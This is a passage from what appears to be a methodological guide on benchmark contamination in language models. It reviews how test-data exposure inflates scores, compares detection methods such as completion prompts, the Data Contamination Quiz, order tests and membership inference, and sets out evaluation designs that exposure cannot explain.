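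Developers now train models on far more text per parameter than the models in the table above, which followed an older rule of about 20 tokens per parameter. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated the insertion with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and about seven times as much text as that rule prescribes. Four copies added about 1 point instead of 15, and 144 copies added 19 instead of 43. The effect again grew with model size, up to 2.7 billion parameters.

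One cause of forgetting is weight decay, a setting that shrinks a model's parameters slightly at every training step. What the model learned at step s survives to the final step T only in the proportion

w = (1 − λγ(s+1)) × (1 − λγ(s+2)) × … × (1 − λγ(T)),

where λ is the strength of the decay and γ(t) the learning rate at step t. If λγ is 0.00003 throughout, 100,000 further steps leave about 5%. In the experiments, models forgot even faster than this. Bordt and colleagues estimate from such products that OLMo-7B has probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data, and Llama 3 405B the first 10%. These are rough estimates, because early data can still influence what a model learns later.

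In pretraining, recent exposure mostly matters more than earlier exposure. When Bordt and colleagues inserted four copies of four benchmarks into a late stage of OLMo-7B's training, accuracy rose by 17 points on average, but 87% of that gain was gone after 13% of the remaining training. In their small models, however, copies spread evenly throughout training had the strongest effect. A popular dataset that appears on many websites would be spread out in this way.

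Tuning is the last stage of training, so the model has little chance to forget what it learned there. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B scored an average of 10.8 points higher after tuning on data that included three copies of six benchmarks than after tuning on a similar amount of clean data.

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* reports an even larger effect. Olmo 3 solved 66.0% of a set of murder-mystery puzzles before tuning and 87.1% after three passes through worked solutions to test puzzles. Tuning on solutions to reworded versions of the puzzles raised the score almost as much, to between 85.8% and 86.8%, so the model seems to have learned how to solve such puzzles rather than memorised particular ones. In Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, rewording the problems eliminated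 the whole gain, because their models were far too small to do the maths and could only reproduce text they had memorised.

Exposure to one dataset can also raise a model's score on another. Bordt and Pawelczyk briefly trained a model on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and its accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge rose by 6.2 points. This is task contamination under controlled conditions, and searching the training data for copies of the ARC-Challenge questions would not have revealed it.

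The remaining factor is whether the labels came with the texts. Jiang and colleagues compared three GPT-2 models. The first was trained on ordinary text, the second also on the test texts, and the third also on the test texts with prompts and answers. On SST-2 film reviews, they scored 48.3%, 54.9% and 51.0%, so the labels didn't appear to help. Jiang and colleagues suggest that classification depends mainly on understanding the text. But 55.8% of these reviews are positive, so all three models did worse than they would have by always answering "positive". The experiment can't show much about labels if none of the models could do the task. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, the answers did help, with scores of 9.1, 9.8 and 11.5.

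The LIAR2 experiment is more informative because it used a much larger model. Exposure to the statements with their labels raised Qwen's score there about four times as much as exposure to the statements alone.

Even when a model has memorised labels, it may not use them. Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*, pretrained BERT models on Wikipedia mixed with labelled texts, then fine-tuned them as classifiers. Before fine-tuning, they measured memorisation as how much more accurately the model filled in hidden labels for texts it had seen than for texts it had not. After fine-tuning, they measured exploitation as the same difference in the classifier's accuracy. With 200 copies of SST-5, a set of film reviews in five classes, memorisation reached 60 points and exploitation almost 40. With 100 copies and ten times as much Wikipedia text, memorisation was 15 points and exploitation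 less than 1.

Exploitation was greatest, at up to 17 points, for labels seen in the first third of pretraining, and absent for those seen in the last third, although the model had still memorized many of them. The lower learning rate late in pretraining partly explains this. The result seems to conflict with the findings on forgetting, but these were small models trained on little text, which left little opportunity for forgetting.

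Memorisation is the more relevant measure for someone who prompts a model, because filling in a hidden label after a text is very close to zero-shot classification. A trained classifier may not use labels that a prompt would retrieve directly.

So a single crawled copy of the school-closure data file, used early in a large model's training, would probably add little to the model's score on those posts. The SemEval stance tweets are a greater concern, because many projects have probably copied their labels since 2016 and a developer could easily have included them in instruction tuning.

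## Testing whether the model has seen the data

Most contamination tests check for something a model could hardly know without having seen it, such as the exact wording of a paragraph. But a model can often work out a class label it hasn't seen. In the earlier example, the model is right on 98% of the posts it has seen with their labels and 80% of the others, so a correct answer is only 1.2 times as likely for a seen post as for an unseen one. Ten correct answers in a row are 7.6 times as likely for seen posts, but calculating this requires the accuracy on unseen posts, which is usually what the researcher wants to measure.

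Mistakes in the gold labels give stronger evidence that the model has seen the data. If an annotator accidentally marked an obviously supportive post "against" and the model gives the same answer, it may well have memorised the label. But most datasets have few such mistakes, and someone has to find them.

A model that completes a long post word for word has almost certainly trained on that post, but it may have done so without the label. Signs that the model trained on the researcher's data file are more useful, because the file has a label beside every post.

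Some tests designed for other tasks don't work for classification. One kind involves asking a model the same question many times and treating very similar answers as a sign of memorisation. Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2024), in *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, point out that such tests can give false alarms when the task restricts the possible answers. A model that answers "neutral" every time may be confident in that answer without having memorised the example.

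### Searching the training text

The strongest test is to search the training text for copies of the test posts with labels nearby, as King and Flanigan did for StarCoder. It is the only test that directly shows what the training text contained.

Few developers make it possible to search their training data. Fu and colleagues checked the ten leading models on a public leaderboard in October 2024 and found that none of the developers had disclosed the training data. Even when a developer names its sources, legal restrictions or dead links can prevent a search.

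A matching phrase may come from a different document, because people reuse phrases. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) measured this overlap in the Pile, a large public collection of training text. They counted what share of each held-out test document's seven-word runs also occurred in the training portion. The average was 32.5% for Wikipedia articles and 76.9% for program code. A search for the school-closure posts should therefore match whole posts or long runs of words, and even then several people may have posted the same slogan. A search for the original wording will also miss translated posts.

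### Asking the model to recite the data

When the training text isn't public, the researcher can ask the model to complete items from the dataset. In *Time Travel in LLMs* (2023), Golchin and Surdeanu took ten items from each portion of a dataset, such as the test set. For each item, they gave the model the dataset's name, the portion's name, the gold label and the beginning of the text, and asked it to finish the text exactly as in the dataset. They counted a portion as contaminated if GPT-4 judged at least one completion to be an exact match or at least two to be very close. By this rule, GPT-4 had seen the test or validation items of AG News, WNLI (pairs of short sentences) and XSum (news summaries).

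The method agreed with human experts on 92% to 100% of the dataset portions. However, the experts judged the same kind of evidence, so their agreement doesn't show how often the method is right about the training data. Golchin and Surdeanu also trained GPT-3.5 on three datasets on purpose, and the method detected all three.

Short items can cause false alarms. One WNLI item describes a dog chasing a cat up a tree and ends "It waited at the top." When asked for a second sentence that follows from this, GPT-4 gave the one in the dataset, "The cat waited at the top." Many people would have written the same sentence without seeing the dataset. A useful check is to repeat the request without the dataset's name, and GPT-4 then wrote a different sentence.

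A bigger problem is that the test can miss contamination. In a second paper, *Data Contamination Quiz* (2023), Golchin and Surdeanu trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 1,000 items from each of two datasets, then asked the models to complete 100 of those items. The models reproduced one item or none. If a model can recite 1% of the items it has seen, a sample of ten has only about a 10% chance of including one it can recite. The prompt also contains the gold label, so even a perfect completion doesn't show that the model remembers the label.

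Asking for rows of the data file can provide better evidence about the labels. Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024), in *Elephants Never Forget*, developed four tests for tables stored as text files:

- The header test shows the first rows and asks for the next ones.
- The row completion test does the same from a random place in the file.
- The feature completion test hides one nearly unique value in a row, such as a name.
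- The first token test asks only for the beginning of the next row.

A model can't consistently reproduce random values unless it has seen them. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 passed the header test on all six popular datasets that were public before 2021 and on none of the five that were newer or harder to obtain. For four of the six datasets, there was also evidence that they had memorised rows from elsewhere in the file. A related paper, also called *Elephants Never Forget* (2024), reports that on Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements, GPT-3.5 completed 35 of 136 rows and GPT-4 completed 125.

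The header test is the easiest to pass because the first rows of popular datasets often appear in programming notebooks, so passing it doesn't show that the model has seen the rest of the file. Bordt, Nori and colleagues consider a positive result definitive evidence of some memorisation, but say that little is known about how often the tests fail to detect memorisation.

The same tests could work on a file of posts. Suppose each row has a long identification number, a post and its label, and the rows are in random order. If the model is given some consecutive rows and produces the number and post from the next one, it has almost certainly seen the file, including the labels.

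### The Data Contamination Quiz

Recognising a text is easier than reciting it. Golchin and Surdeanu's quiz gives the model four versions of a test item and asks which one is in the dataset. GPT-4 writes the false versions by replacing some words with synonyms. The fifth option is always "none of the provided options".

Models tend to prefer certain positions in a list, so the procedure begins by measuring this bias:

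1. Give the model a quiz in which options A to D are all false versions. With 100 questions, any of these positions that it picks fewer than 20 times counts as non-preferred.
2. Put the original text in a non-preferred position and repeat the quiz. Do this for each non-preferred position, and keep the highest share of correct answers.
3. Correct this share for chance with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

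Here "observed" is the highest share of correct answers, and "expected" is how often the model picked the same position when every version was false.

On the training portion of AG News, GPT-4 first picked A 29 times, E 71 times and the other positions never. It then picked the original 88 times out of 100 when the original was in position B, 80 times when it was in C and 75 times when it was in D. Because GPT-4 never picked B at first, the expected share for B is 0, so κ equals the observed share, 0.88.

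The correction matters more for GPT-3.5 on IMDB film reviews. Its best score was 55%, and the published κ implies that it had picked the same position 16% of the time in the first quiz. The corrected score is (0.55 − 0.16) / (1 − 0.16) = 0.46. Golchin and Surdeanu report this as a range of 46% to 55%. The table shows their results for the test or validation portions of five classification datasets.

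| Dataset | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 (70B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 82% | 46–55% | 4–14% |
| AG News (topics) | 91% | 80–82% | 17–23% |
| Yelp (reviews) | 80% | 12–13% | 15–16% |
| RTE (entailment) | 60% | 65–71% | 30–40% |
| WNLI (entailment) | 45–51% | 7–13% | 11–23% |

The quiz worked well in the experiment where Golchin and Surdeanu trained the models themselves. The highest scores were 70% to 87% when the model had seen all 100 items, 47% to 49% when it had seen half of them, and 2% to 5% when it had seen none.

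All the versions of an item in the quiz carry the same gold label, so the model only has to recognise the wording. GPT-4's 91% on AG News therefore doesn't mean that it has memorised 91% of the labels, and the quiz can't distinguish input-only exposure from test-item contamination. It is also unreliable for single items because, as Fu and colleagues note, a model can pick the right version by luck.

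A model may also choose the original without having seen it, because the synonyms sound slightly unnatural. Kappa doesn't correct for this, because the first quiz contains no originals. The low scores on unseen items suggest that this wasn't a serious problem for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, but newer models may be better at detecting awkward wording. Slang and hashtags would probably make the original school-closure posts especially easy to pick out.

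This matters for *Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026), which applied the quiz to SARA, a tax law dataset. One task in SARA is to decide whether a statement follows from the facts of a case and the tax statutes. The table compares some of the quiz results with accuracy on that task.

| Model | Quiz result | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25–29% | 83.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 31–37% | 85.7% |
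| Claude Sonnet 4 | 35–44% | 89.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 47–57% | 93.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 67–73% | 89.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78–82% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91–92% | 94.9% |

Across the nine models with both figures, the correlation between the lower quiz result and accuracy is about 0.70. Kordjamshidi and colleagues call the association strong but caution that it doesn't establish a cause. They also tested the models on altered cases. The more accurate models are mostly newer and more capable, which could help them both apply the statutes and spot the original wording. Running the quiz on cases the models can't have seen would help show whether the correlation comes from general capability or from having seen the data.

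### Comparing the published order with shuffled ones

A data file usually has a fixed order, and a model trained on the file may have learned that order. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) presents a statistical test for this. The test requires the file in its published order and a model that provides token probabilities.

The researcher divides the file into shards, such as 50 groups of 20 consecutive posts. For each shard i, a program computes

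s(i) = log P(published order) − average of log P(shuffled order),

where the average covers several random shuffles of the posts in that shard. If the model has never seen the file and its order is random, s(i) should average zero. A t-test gives the probability of an average at least as high as the observed one if that is so.

Oren and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia text mixed with ten test sets. Their contamination test missed all three sets that appeared once, with p-values from 0.16 to 0.48. For sets with ten or more copies, the p-values were below one in a billion. The test became reliable at about four copies.

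They then tested four public models, including Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, on eight benchmarks and found little evidence of contamination. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral on a set of school science questions, which they considered borderline because they ran so many tests. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the test to multilingual datasets and found p-values below 0.001 for instruction-tuned versions of Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral. One of the datasets was PAWS-X, in which the task is to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing.

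The test controls false alarms only if every order of the items was equally likely to begin with. If the school-closure file is in date order, neighbouring posts will often discuss the same events, and a model may assign the published order a higher probability than other orders even if it has never seen the file. Oren and colleagues checked for such patterns with BioMedLM, a model trained only on biomedical text, so the test should give no positive results for it. They also recommend that dataset creators shuffle their files before publishing them and state that they did.

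A positive result on a shuffled file is also strong evidence that the model has seen the labels, provided that the order exists only in a file that includes them. The test can easily miss labelled data used for instruction tuning, because developers may reorder the examples.

### Membership inference

Membership inference means trying to determine whether a particular text was in a model's training data, usually from the probabilities the model assigns to the text's tokens. The simplest method averages the tokens' log-probabilities, assuming that texts seen in training are more predictable to the model. A variant, Min-K%, averages only the least probable tokens, such as the lowest 20%, because unseen texts may contain more surprising words. Other methods correct for texts that are easy to predict even if the model hasn't seen them, for instance by comparing the score with another model's.

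Researchers measure these methods by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen seen text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unseen one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Duan and colleagues tested five methods on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, whose training text is public. The AUC was below 0.6 for every kind of text except program code, where it reached about 0.72.

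They give two main reasons for this: models see most texts only about once among a huge number of others, so they memorise little of any one text, and unseen texts share many phrases with seen ones. Even when a model had seen a text, changing a few words was often enough for the methods to classify it as unseen.

Duan and colleagues attribute some earlier successes to differences in date between the seen and unseen texts. If the seen texts are older, a method may only be detecting changes in subject or vocabulary. A researcher who compared posts from the epidemic with posts from this year could get a high AUC for the same reason.

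Fu and colleagues confirmed the weak results on pretraining data for Pythia and OLMo 2, with AUCs close to 0.5. On fine-tuning data, AUCs ranged from near chance to 0.99, depending on the dataset. They also reviewed 50 papers, identified eight assumptions behind the detection methods, and concluded that six of the assumptions can fail.

### Translated data and newer models

These methods can miss exposure that raises a model's score. In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026) trained four models on Arabic translations of MMLU questions, then tested them on the English originals. The table shows the models' accuracy after training on none of the translated questions and on all of them.

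| Model | No translated questions | All translated questions |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 57.7% | 69.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.2% | 43.1% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.3% | 58.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 22.0% | 28.4% |

Min-K%++, an improved version of Min-K%, had AUCs of only 0.33 to 0.44 on the English questions. Another test checked whether a model remembered an answer's original position after the options had moved. It gave a clear signal only for Llama at higher exposure and Gemma at the lowest. Comparing answers across English, Arabic and French worked better. Without the translated data, Qwen gave the same answer in all three languages on 9% of questions, compared with up to 80% with it. But Abbas and colleagues warn that a model can also answer consistently for other reasons.

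Later training can hide contamination too. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* reports that ten detectors became less accurate after the models went through reinforcement learning, and that most were close to chance when the contaminated training was the final stage.

A newer approach is to test whether showing the model other items from the dataset helps it predict a text. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025), which introduced one such method, CoDeC, reports that these items usually help if the dataset is new to the model but add nothing if the model has already seen it. Training on related data can also produce a positive result, so a positive result doesn't show that the model saw the test items themselves.

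CoDeC needs token probabilities, but *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) presents a version that needs only the model's next token. It counts how often adding other items turns a right prediction wrong or a wrong one right. In a patent text that Pythia had seen, the extra items spoiled 11 predictions and fixed 2, so 85% of the changes were harmful. In a patent text it had not seen, they spoiled 1 and fixed 10, so 9% were harmful.

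On 11 open models with known training data, this method separated seen from unseen datasets with an average AUC of 0.95. CoDeC reached 0.96, prompting the model for verbatim completions reached 0.73, and Min-K% reached 0.60. The unseen datasets were all newer than the training data, which may have inflated these figures. However, Lau and colleagues argue that the difference in dates doesn't easily explain why extra items made predictions worse.

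The results on commercial models were much less encouraging. Lau and colleagues judged the test unreliable for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the models usually replied as an assistant instead of continuing the text. For Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, datasets the models had probably seen scored about the same as datasets from 2026. One reason may be that strong models already predict familiar kinds of text so well that extra items change very little.

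### How to read a result

The value of a test result depends on how often the test detects real exposure and how often it raises a false alarm. When Lau and colleagues allowed each method to flag 5% of unseen datasets, theirs detected 89% of the seen ones and Min-K% detected 13%. Suppose a researcher starts out thinking it equally likely that a model has or hasn't seen a dataset. By Bayes' rule, a flag from Lau and colleagues' method raises the probability that the model has seen it from 50% to about 95%, and the absence of a flag lowers it to about 10%. With Min-K%, the corresponding probabilities are about 72% and 48%.

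| Method | Before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lau and colleagues' method | 50% | 95% | 10% |
| Min-K% | 50% | 73% | 48% |

A negative result from Min-K% is almost no evidence that the model hasn't seen the data. Even the 10% figure for the better method applies only to models like those in the experiment, which were much older than today's commercial models.

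The tests also provide evidence of different things, and most can miss exposure easily.

| Test | What it needs | What a positive result suggests | How it can miss exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus search | The training text | The text was there, and any label found beside it | Paraphrases, translations, labels stored elsewhere |
| Completing an item | Written answers | The model trained on the text | The model can't recite most of what it has seen |
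| Reproducing rows | Written answers | The model saw the data file, including any labels in it | Unknown, but probably often |
| Quiz | Written answers | The model recognises the wording | The model saw a reworded copy |
| Order test | Token probabilities | The model saw the file in its published order | Too few copies, or a different order |
| Membership inference | Token probabilities | Little without other evidence | Most pretraining text leaves too weak a signal |

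None of the last five tests can rule out task contamination, because they look only for one dataset.

### Testing a closed model without probabilities

If a hosted model returns only written answers, the researcher can't use the order test or ordinary membership inference. Lau and colleagues' method is sometimes possible, but it requires an interface that lets the user write the beginning of the model's reply, and some providers have withdrawn this feature for newer models. The other options are still worth trying on a published dataset:

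1. Compare the dataset's publication date with the model's training cutoff. If the labels were private until after the cutoff, test-item contamination is much less likely.
2. Ask for completions of about 100 long posts, with and without the dataset's name. Ten posts are too few.
3. Show consecutive rows from several places in the file and ask for the next row, including its identification number and label.
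4. Run the quiz on 100 test posts and on 100 similar posts that the model can't have seen. Have the same model write the false versions for both sets.
5. Ask the model for labelled examples of the task, as Li and Flanigan did, to look for task contamination.

The comparison in step 4 shows how often the model picks the original without having seen it. If it picks the original 60% of the time for the test posts and 55% for the unseen ones, the quiz provides little evidence of exposure. A result of 60% against 5% would be hard to explain without exposure, as long as the two sets are similar in style and subject. The unseen posts should come from an unpublished part of the same collection if possible, since newer posts may differ in other ways. Step 3 also sends gold labels to the provider, so the form of access should rule out training on them.

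*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, recommends recording what kind of contamination a test was designed to detect, what access it required, which data the researcher used to calibrate it, how often it gave false alarms, and how long before the training cutoff the benchmark came out. If every test is negative, the report on the school-closure posts should say that these tests found no sign of exposure, not that the model hadn't seen the data.

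## Designing a comparison that exposure cannot explain

Instead of testing for exposure, a researcher can design the comparison so that exposure either can't help the model or helps it by an amount the researcher can estimate.

| Design | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Texts written and labelled after the model's release | Input-only exposure, test-item contamination | Task contamination; new texts may be easier or harder |
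| Private texts, newly labelled | The same, if nobody has published or uploaded them | Task contamination; outsiders can't check the labels |
| Altered items | Recall of the exact wording | Task contamination; alterations may make labels wrong |
| Invented label scheme | Test-item contamination, labelled examples of that exact task | Input-only exposure; practice on related tasks |
| Inputs without the decisive part | Success through background knowledge alone | Recall triggered by the part that is missing |
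| Model with open training data | Whatever a search can find | Paraphrases; other models may behave differently |

### New and private texts

For the school-closure task, the researcher could collect posts about a closure announced last month and have annotators label them. The model can't have memorised those labels if its training had already ended. But a stated cutoff usually refers to pretraining, as *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) points out, and later stages of training may include newer data. Texts from after the model's release are therefore safer than texts from after its cutoff.

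The texts and labels can also have different dates. If annotators label old posts for the first time, the labels are new, but the model may have trained on the posts. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026), a benchmark of newly published texts, warns that a model may have seen the same content elsewhere. The benchmark also needs regular updates, because later models may train on its texts.

Asking the model about the new texts is a weak check of whether it has already seen them. *IdeaScientist* (2026) gave models the titles of ten recent research papers and found no reliable recall of their contents, but notes that this can't rule out contamination.

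Private texts, such as answers to an unpublished survey, avoid the problem of dates. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison in which some models were up to 13% less accurate on a non-public counterpart of GSM8K than on GSM8K itself. It also points out that testing a hosted model can expose the private data to its provider, and that secrecy makes independent checks harder. A partial remedy is to publish a cryptographic hash of the labelled file before the test and the file itself afterwards, so that readers can confirm nobody changed the labels in between.

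Neither design removes task contamination. A model that learned from labelled tweets about closures in 2020 can apply what it learned to posts from 2026.

### Why new data is not enough

New texts may be easier or harder than old ones for reasons unrelated to exposure. *Knowledge Synthesis Review Framework* (2026) compared models' accuracy at extracting information from news and media documents. GPT-5 was right 86.7% of the time on 27 documents from after the training cutoff, compared with 80.0% on the full set, and Claude and Gemini also did better on the newer documents. The newer documents were mostly uniform articles from major outlets, which are easier to extract information from. Exposure could still have improved accuracy on the older documents, but this comparison would not have shown it.

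Running a trained classifier on both sets gives an estimate of how much harder the new texts are. Suppose the results for the school-closure posts are as follows.

| System | Old posts | New posts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted model | 90% | 80% | −10 |
| Trained classifier | 88% | 84% | −4 |
| Gap between them | +2 | −4 | −6 |

The trained classifier lost 4 points, which serves as the estimate of general difficulty. The prompted model lost 10, so general difficulty doesn't explain 6 of them. In symbols,

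unexplained loss = (P_old − P_new) − (T_old − T_new),

where P is the prompted model's accuracy and T the trained classifier's. Economists call this kind of comparison difference-in-differences. It assumes that without exposure, both systems would have lost the same number of points.

That assumption can fail in either direction. A classifier trained on posts from 2020 may do badly on new slang that a language model understands. Its drop in performance then overstates how much harder the new posts are, and the comparison can miss exposure. Retraining the classifier on the same number of new posts removes this handicap. But if the annotators have also changed how they apply the codebook, the retrained classifier learns the new convention while the prompted model doesn't, and the resulting gap can look like exposure. Both versions are worth running and reporting.

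The baseline must not have seen the old test posts either. Naive Bayes is safe because it learns only from the examples it is given, but a pretrained encoder should be older than the dataset.

The result also depends a little on whether increases in error are compared in percentage points or as proportions. In the example, the trained classifier's error rate rose by a third, from 12% to 16%. If the prompted model's error rate had also risen by a third, it would have gone from 10% to 13.3%, leaving 6.7 points unexplained instead of 6. The two results can differ much more when the systems' starting error rates are far apart.

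Sample size is a bigger concern. With 500 posts in each set, the standard error of the unexplained loss is about 3 points if all the errors are independent, so a loss of 6 points is barely distinguishable from chance. With 2,000 posts in each set, the standard error falls to about 1.6 points. The true uncertainty is usually smaller because both systems tend to misclassify the same posts.

Even a reliable 6-point loss doesn't prove contamination, because the researcher may have tuned the prompt on old posts, or the model may know more about the earlier debate. A loss of zero is only weak evidence against task contamination, which can help the model equally on old and new posts.

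### What TabLens found

*Do You Even Need More Data?* (Grushina, Kuvshinova and colleagues, 2026) makes this kind of comparison with tables instead of texts. Its benchmark, TabLens, includes 24 established public datasets and 8 published after October 2024. Each row describes, for example, a patient or a bank customer, and the task is to predict which of two outcomes is true, such as whether the patient has diabetes.

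The language models received a description of the task but no labelled rows. The baseline was TabPFN-3 Plus, a model designed for tables, which received 16 labelled rows. The table gives the average AUC for ranking positive rows above negative ones.

| System | 24 established datasets | 8 newer datasets | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.731 | 0.664 | −0.067 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.699 | 0.657 | −0.042 |
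| Qwen3-8B | 0.689 | 0.657 | −0.032 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.608 | 0.587 | −0.021 |
| TabPFN-3 Plus, 16 labels | 0.736 | 0.693 | −0.043 |

GPT-4o-mini lost 0.024 more than the TabPFN baseline, Qwen3-14B lost about as much as the baseline, and the two smaller models lost less. Elsewhere, the same paper reports a larger fall for TabPFN, from 0.772 to 0.695. By that figure, every language model lost less than the baseline. Grushina and colleagues conclude that the newer datasets are probably just harder.

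The evidence for that reading is thin, although the reading is reasonable. TabPFN's scores typically varied by 0.06 to 0.07 between runs with different labelled rows, which is more than any of the differences being compared. GPT-4o-mini's scores on the eight newer datasets ranged from 0.522 to 0.995, so a different choice of datasets could have changed the average considerably. The scoring also replaced any AUC below 0.5 with 1 minus that AUC, which gives credit for ranking rows backwards and can hide a drop below chance.

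The dates do not fully rule out exposure either, because the Qwen3 models came out in 2025 and their later training could have included some of the newer datasets. The table leaves out a fifth language model, GLM-4.7 Flash, because it is recent enough that its pretraining could have included them.

The results show that a model can do about as well as a small trained baseline on famous public datasets without an obvious advantage from memory. They are weaker evidence of how much exposure matters for text, because a post is easier to recognise than a row of measurements. Most of the targets in TabLens are also recorded outcomes, not annotators' judgements, so annotation conventions matter less there.

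TabLens also has eight datasets with free-text columns. Given only the text, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.687 without labelled examples, while TabPFN scored 0.539 with 16. But that experiment didn't compare old and new datasets, so it can't show how much of the advantage came from exposure.

### Altering the items

Another approach is to change the test items enough that remembering the originals is no help. *CoreEval* does this by putting recent news into existing datasets, including the SemEval stance tweets:

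1. A language model picks out the people, places and organisations in a text.
2. A program looks them up in GDELT, a database of news events, starting from the release date of the newest open model in the study.
3. The language model replaces old facts with newer ones, keeping the style and the gold label.
4. A further check looks for factual errors and labels that no longer fit, and sends faulty texts back for rewriting.

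To test this, the researchers trained eight open models on each dataset's training portion, with and without the labelled test items. In stance classification, adding the test items raised macro-F1 by an average of 8.2 points for the original tweets, 3.2 for tweets that had only been reworded, and 2.3 for the updated ones. Updating therefore removed most of the benefit of the leak, though rewording alone removed more than half.

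Models trained on only the test items gained 29.0 points over their zero-shot scores on the original tweets and still gained 18.5 on the updated ones. Much of the remaining gain probably comes from learning the task, including the annotators' conventions, and changing the names and events doesn't remove that. Leaking the tweets without labels had almost no effect on stance classification, whereas leaking unlabelled text in the LIAR2 experiment added about 5 points.

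The alterations can also make labels wrong. Five evaluators checked a sample of 50 items and judged the stance labels 96% accurate. If 4% of the labels are wrong, that alone could lower a good model's score by about 4 points, close to the average drops *CoreEval* found for commercial and open models. Running a trained classifier on both versions would help separate this effect from contamination.

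### Renaming or inventing the labels

The researcher can also keep the posts and change the categories. Renaming "for", "against" and "neutral" to A, B and C stops the model from repeating a memorised word. But the definitions still show which letter means "against", so a model that remembers the gold label can translate it into the matching letter.

Renaming can also remove useful information. When Grushina and colleagues replaced the column names in their tables with placeholders but kept the task description, GPT-4o-mini's AUC fell from 0.728 to 0.641. The real names may have helped the model recall the dataset, or may only have helped it interpret the numbers, and name masking leaves the same ambiguity.

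An invented labelling rule is a stronger test. Suppose the old codebook counts posts that call for hybrid teaching as neutral, and a new one counts them as opposition to closures. Annotators relabel 500 old posts, and the label changes for 100 of them. A model that reproduces the old labels will get all 100 wrong. If the model gives the new label for 85 of them, it must be using the new definition, even if it has memorised the whole original dataset.

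A poor result is harder to interpret, because the model may be recalling old labels, or it may be following the ordinary meaning of "neutral" and ignoring the definition, as some typed decision models do. Replacing the label names with letters would help distinguish these explanations. A good result doesn't rule out that the model learned to recognise stance from other labelled data. The design also requires new annotation, the expense that prompting was supposed to avoid, though a few hundred posts may be enough.

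### Removing the decisive part

If a model still gives the right label after the researcher removes the evidence for it, something other than that evidence must be helping. *Does an LLM Need the Citation Sentence?* (Bezerra and Amancio, 2026) applied this idea to classifying citation intent, the reason one research paper cites another. A paper might cite earlier work as background or because it uses the same method.

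The test items were 92 from ACL-ARC, which has six classes, and 1,466 from SciCite, which has three. The table shows the macro-F1 of one model, gpt-oss-20b, given no labelled examples.

| What the prompt contained | ACL-ARC | SciCite |
|---|---|---|
| The sentence containing the citation | 0.617 | 0.736 |
| The sentence, both papers' abstracts and author lists | 0.513 | 0.749 |
| Abstracts only | 0.202 | 0.426 |
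| Author lists only | 0.145 | 0.345 |

Always giving the most frequent label would score roughly 0.10 on ACL-ARC and 0.23 on SciCite. The abstracts therefore helped somewhat, but the author lists barely helped. All eight models that Bezerra and Amancio tested did better with the sentence than without it. With author lists alone, the models were not noticeably more accurate for highly cited papers, although they should have been if they were recognising famous work.

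These results make it unlikely that the models succeed through knowledge of the papers or authors alone. They are much weaker evidence against test-item contamination, because a model that had memorised the whole dataset might do just as badly without the missing sentence, which is the most likely cue for recalling a label. Bezerra and Amancio also hoped to compare cited papers from before and after the models' cutoffs, but the datasets contain no papers recent enough.

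For the school-closure posts, the researcher could delete the words that express an opinion and keep everything else, including the author's name and the date. Two annotators should then label what is left, to check whether other clues to the stance remain. If the annotators recover the original label for 45% of the posts and the model does so for 75%, the model is probably using knowledge of the author or a memory of the post.

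### Open training data and deliberate insertion

When a model's training text is public, the researcher can search it for the test posts and score the model only on those that don't appear, though this method has the same limits as the StarCoder audit. Comparing two models that differ only in their exposure gives a more direct answer. The Hubble models come in such pairs, trained in the same way except that the training text of one model also included test items from five benchmarks.

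*Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* uses these pairs to test a way of correcting a contaminated score. The method, called spiking, works as follows:

1. The developer picks test items at random, inserts them a known number of times, and leaves similar items out.
2. After training, the developer computes a membership score, such as Min-K%++, for both groups. A simple curve fitted to these scores converts any item's score into a probability m that the model has seen the item.
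3. A second model's confidence provides an estimate q of the probability that the trained model would have answered correctly without exposure.
4. The corrected accuracy is the average over all test items of

m × q + (1 − m) × y,

where y is 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if it didn't. For example, if the model is right on an item with m = 0.9 and q = 0.6, the item counts as 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.64 of a correct answer.

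The researchers simulated test sets of 500 MMLU questions, 30% of which the model had seen. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error in the estimated accuracy, in percentage points.

| Which questions the model had seen | Copies of each | No correction | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Random | 16 | 6.4 | 1.4 |
| Random | 64 or 256 | 13.1 | 1.8 |
| Easy ones | 64 or 256 | 0.5 | 11.2 |
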